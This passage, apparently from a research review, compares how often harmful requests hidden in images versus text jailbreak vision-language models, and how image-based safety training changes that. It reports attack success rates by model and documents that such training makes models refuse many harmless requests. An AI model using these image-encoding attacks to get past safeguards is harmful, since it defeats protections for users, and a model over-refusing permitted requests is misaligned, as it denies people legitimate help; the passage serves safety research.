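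Attention is even weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B attended disproportionately to the parts of an attack image that carried the request, but that the share of attention on those parts did not vary with the attack success rate. The analysis of Gemma therefore offers a possible explanation for one model, and confirming it would require an intervention.

### An encoding that worked better as an image

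Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, found that harmful requests encoded in images succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 40.9% of the time, compared with 10.7% for a similar encoding in text. They conclude that safety training on text does not automatically protect a model against harmful requests in images. Their result seems to contradict MMJailBench, where typed instructions succeeded more often on average.

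Both rates count a request as successful if any of five attempts worked. With a single attempt, the rates were 15.1% and 4.4%. The image version still succeeded more than three times as often, but the gap shrank from 30 percentage points to 11.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was also unusual among the six models. These are the rates for the same attack with five attempts:

| Model | Encoded in text | Encoded in an image |
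|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7% | 40.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The percentages fit a set of 159 requests, so the gap is four requests for GPT-5.2 and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A different attack in the same paper reversed the result for Claude Haiku 4.5, succeeding 39.6% of the time as text and 13.8% as images. Images are therefore more effective than text only for certain combinations of model and attack.

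The two papers also test different abilities. In MMJailBench, the instruction in the image is legible, so a model that reads it can recognise the words it learned to refuse as text. A model must decode an encoded request before it can recognise such words, and it may do this differently for images and text.

Results from Li and colleagues fit this account. They asked ten open-weight models a neutral question about an image that either showed a harmful scene or spelled out a harmful request. All ten models refused the written requests more often than the scenes. InternVL3.5-8B refused 89.2% of the written requests and 57.8% of the scenes, and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused 61.7% and 10.4%, respectively. The comparison is imperfect because a photograph may leave open the aim that a written request states exactly.

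They also searched each model for individual units that drive refusals. Using harmful text, they found between 48 and 130 units per model. Setting these units to their usual values for safe requests lowered refusals of direct harmful requests by an average of 43 points. The same search with harmful images found at most nine units per model, and altering those changed refusals by only about 1 point. Unlike the analysis of Gemma, this intervention shows that the units found with text affect the models' decisions. It does not rule out a visual safety mechanism spread over many units.

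### Safety training on images

If models learn to refuse mainly from text, training them on harmful images might close the gap. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared training older open-weight models on harmful text requests with training them on VLGuard, a set of about 2,000 unsafe and 1,000 harmless examples with images. VLGuard was used first with its original short refusals and then with answers that explain the danger.

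They tested the results on FigStep, the typographic jailbreak described above, and on MSSBench, where the same request can be safe or unsafe depending on the picture. In unsafe situations, the correct response is to warn or refuse.

| Model and training | FigStep ASR | Correct, safe situations | Correct, unsafe situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, original | 58.5% | 99.2% | 5.0% |
| Text | 18.8% | 99.6% | 3.8% |
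| Images, short refusals | 0.0% | 64.4% | 62.1% |
| Images, explained answers | 0.2% | 91.2% | 23.0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B, original | 38.8% | 99.7% | 3.0% |
| Text | 30.6% | 99.3% | 1.0% |
| Images, short refusals | 0.0% | 63.3% | 60.3% |
| Images, explained answers | 0.6% | 88.3% | 35.4% |

Image training almost eliminated FigStep's success in both models. Text training helped much less in those models, but it lowered the attack success rate from 50.0% to 3.6% in a third, LLaVA-1.5-13B. Safety learned from text can therefore carry over to images, but not reliably.

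The training also made the models refuse many harmless requests. After training with short refusals, Qwen2-VL-7B rejected 42.2% of safe requests when they came with a plain white image and 17.6% when the same requests were text alone. Ding and colleagues conclude that the model was rejecting images in general rather than recognising harmful intent.

That conclusion goes a little too far, because Qwen did distinguish the situations to some extent. A model that refused the same share of requests in both situations would have two accuracy scores that add up to 100%, and Qwen's add up to 126%. InternVL's scores add up to 124% with either kind of answer, so the explained answers seem to have made it refuse less often without making it much better at telling safe situations from unsafe ones.

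Safety training also makes newer models refuse more harmless requests. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which training Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on VLGuard raised its refusal rate on harmless requests from 21.0% to 95.0%. A method that trains the model to reason about safety raised the rate to 64.0%.

Researchers disagree about how much image training is necessary. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) reports that training on images alone gave an ASR 4 to 7 points lower than training on images and text together, and concludes that safety does not transfer between the two. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) finds that internal directions linked to refusal in text also work for inputs with images. It also finds that an image can push even a harmless request along such a direction, which might explain some of the unnecessary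 refusals. In *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026), models learned which of several conflicting instructions to prioritize. Training with images, or with images and text, reduced multimodal jailbreaks the most, even though the training data contained no safety examples.

FigStep puts plainly written requests into images. MMJailBench found that such attacks were, on average, already less successful than typed ones. An ASR near zero on FigStep is therefore weak evidence that a model resists false credentials or encoded requests. Testing a model on MMJailBench before and after image training would show whether the training also protects against attacks that use documents and scenes. The test would also need harmless requests with genuine documents, because a model that distrusts every permit would be of little use for office work.

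Azulay and colleagues recommend checking the model's reply as well. In their test, a small text classifier flagged most harmful replies to encoded images and rarely flagged refusals. Checking the reply works the same way whether the request arrived as text, a picture or both, and it doesn't change the model's refusal threshold.
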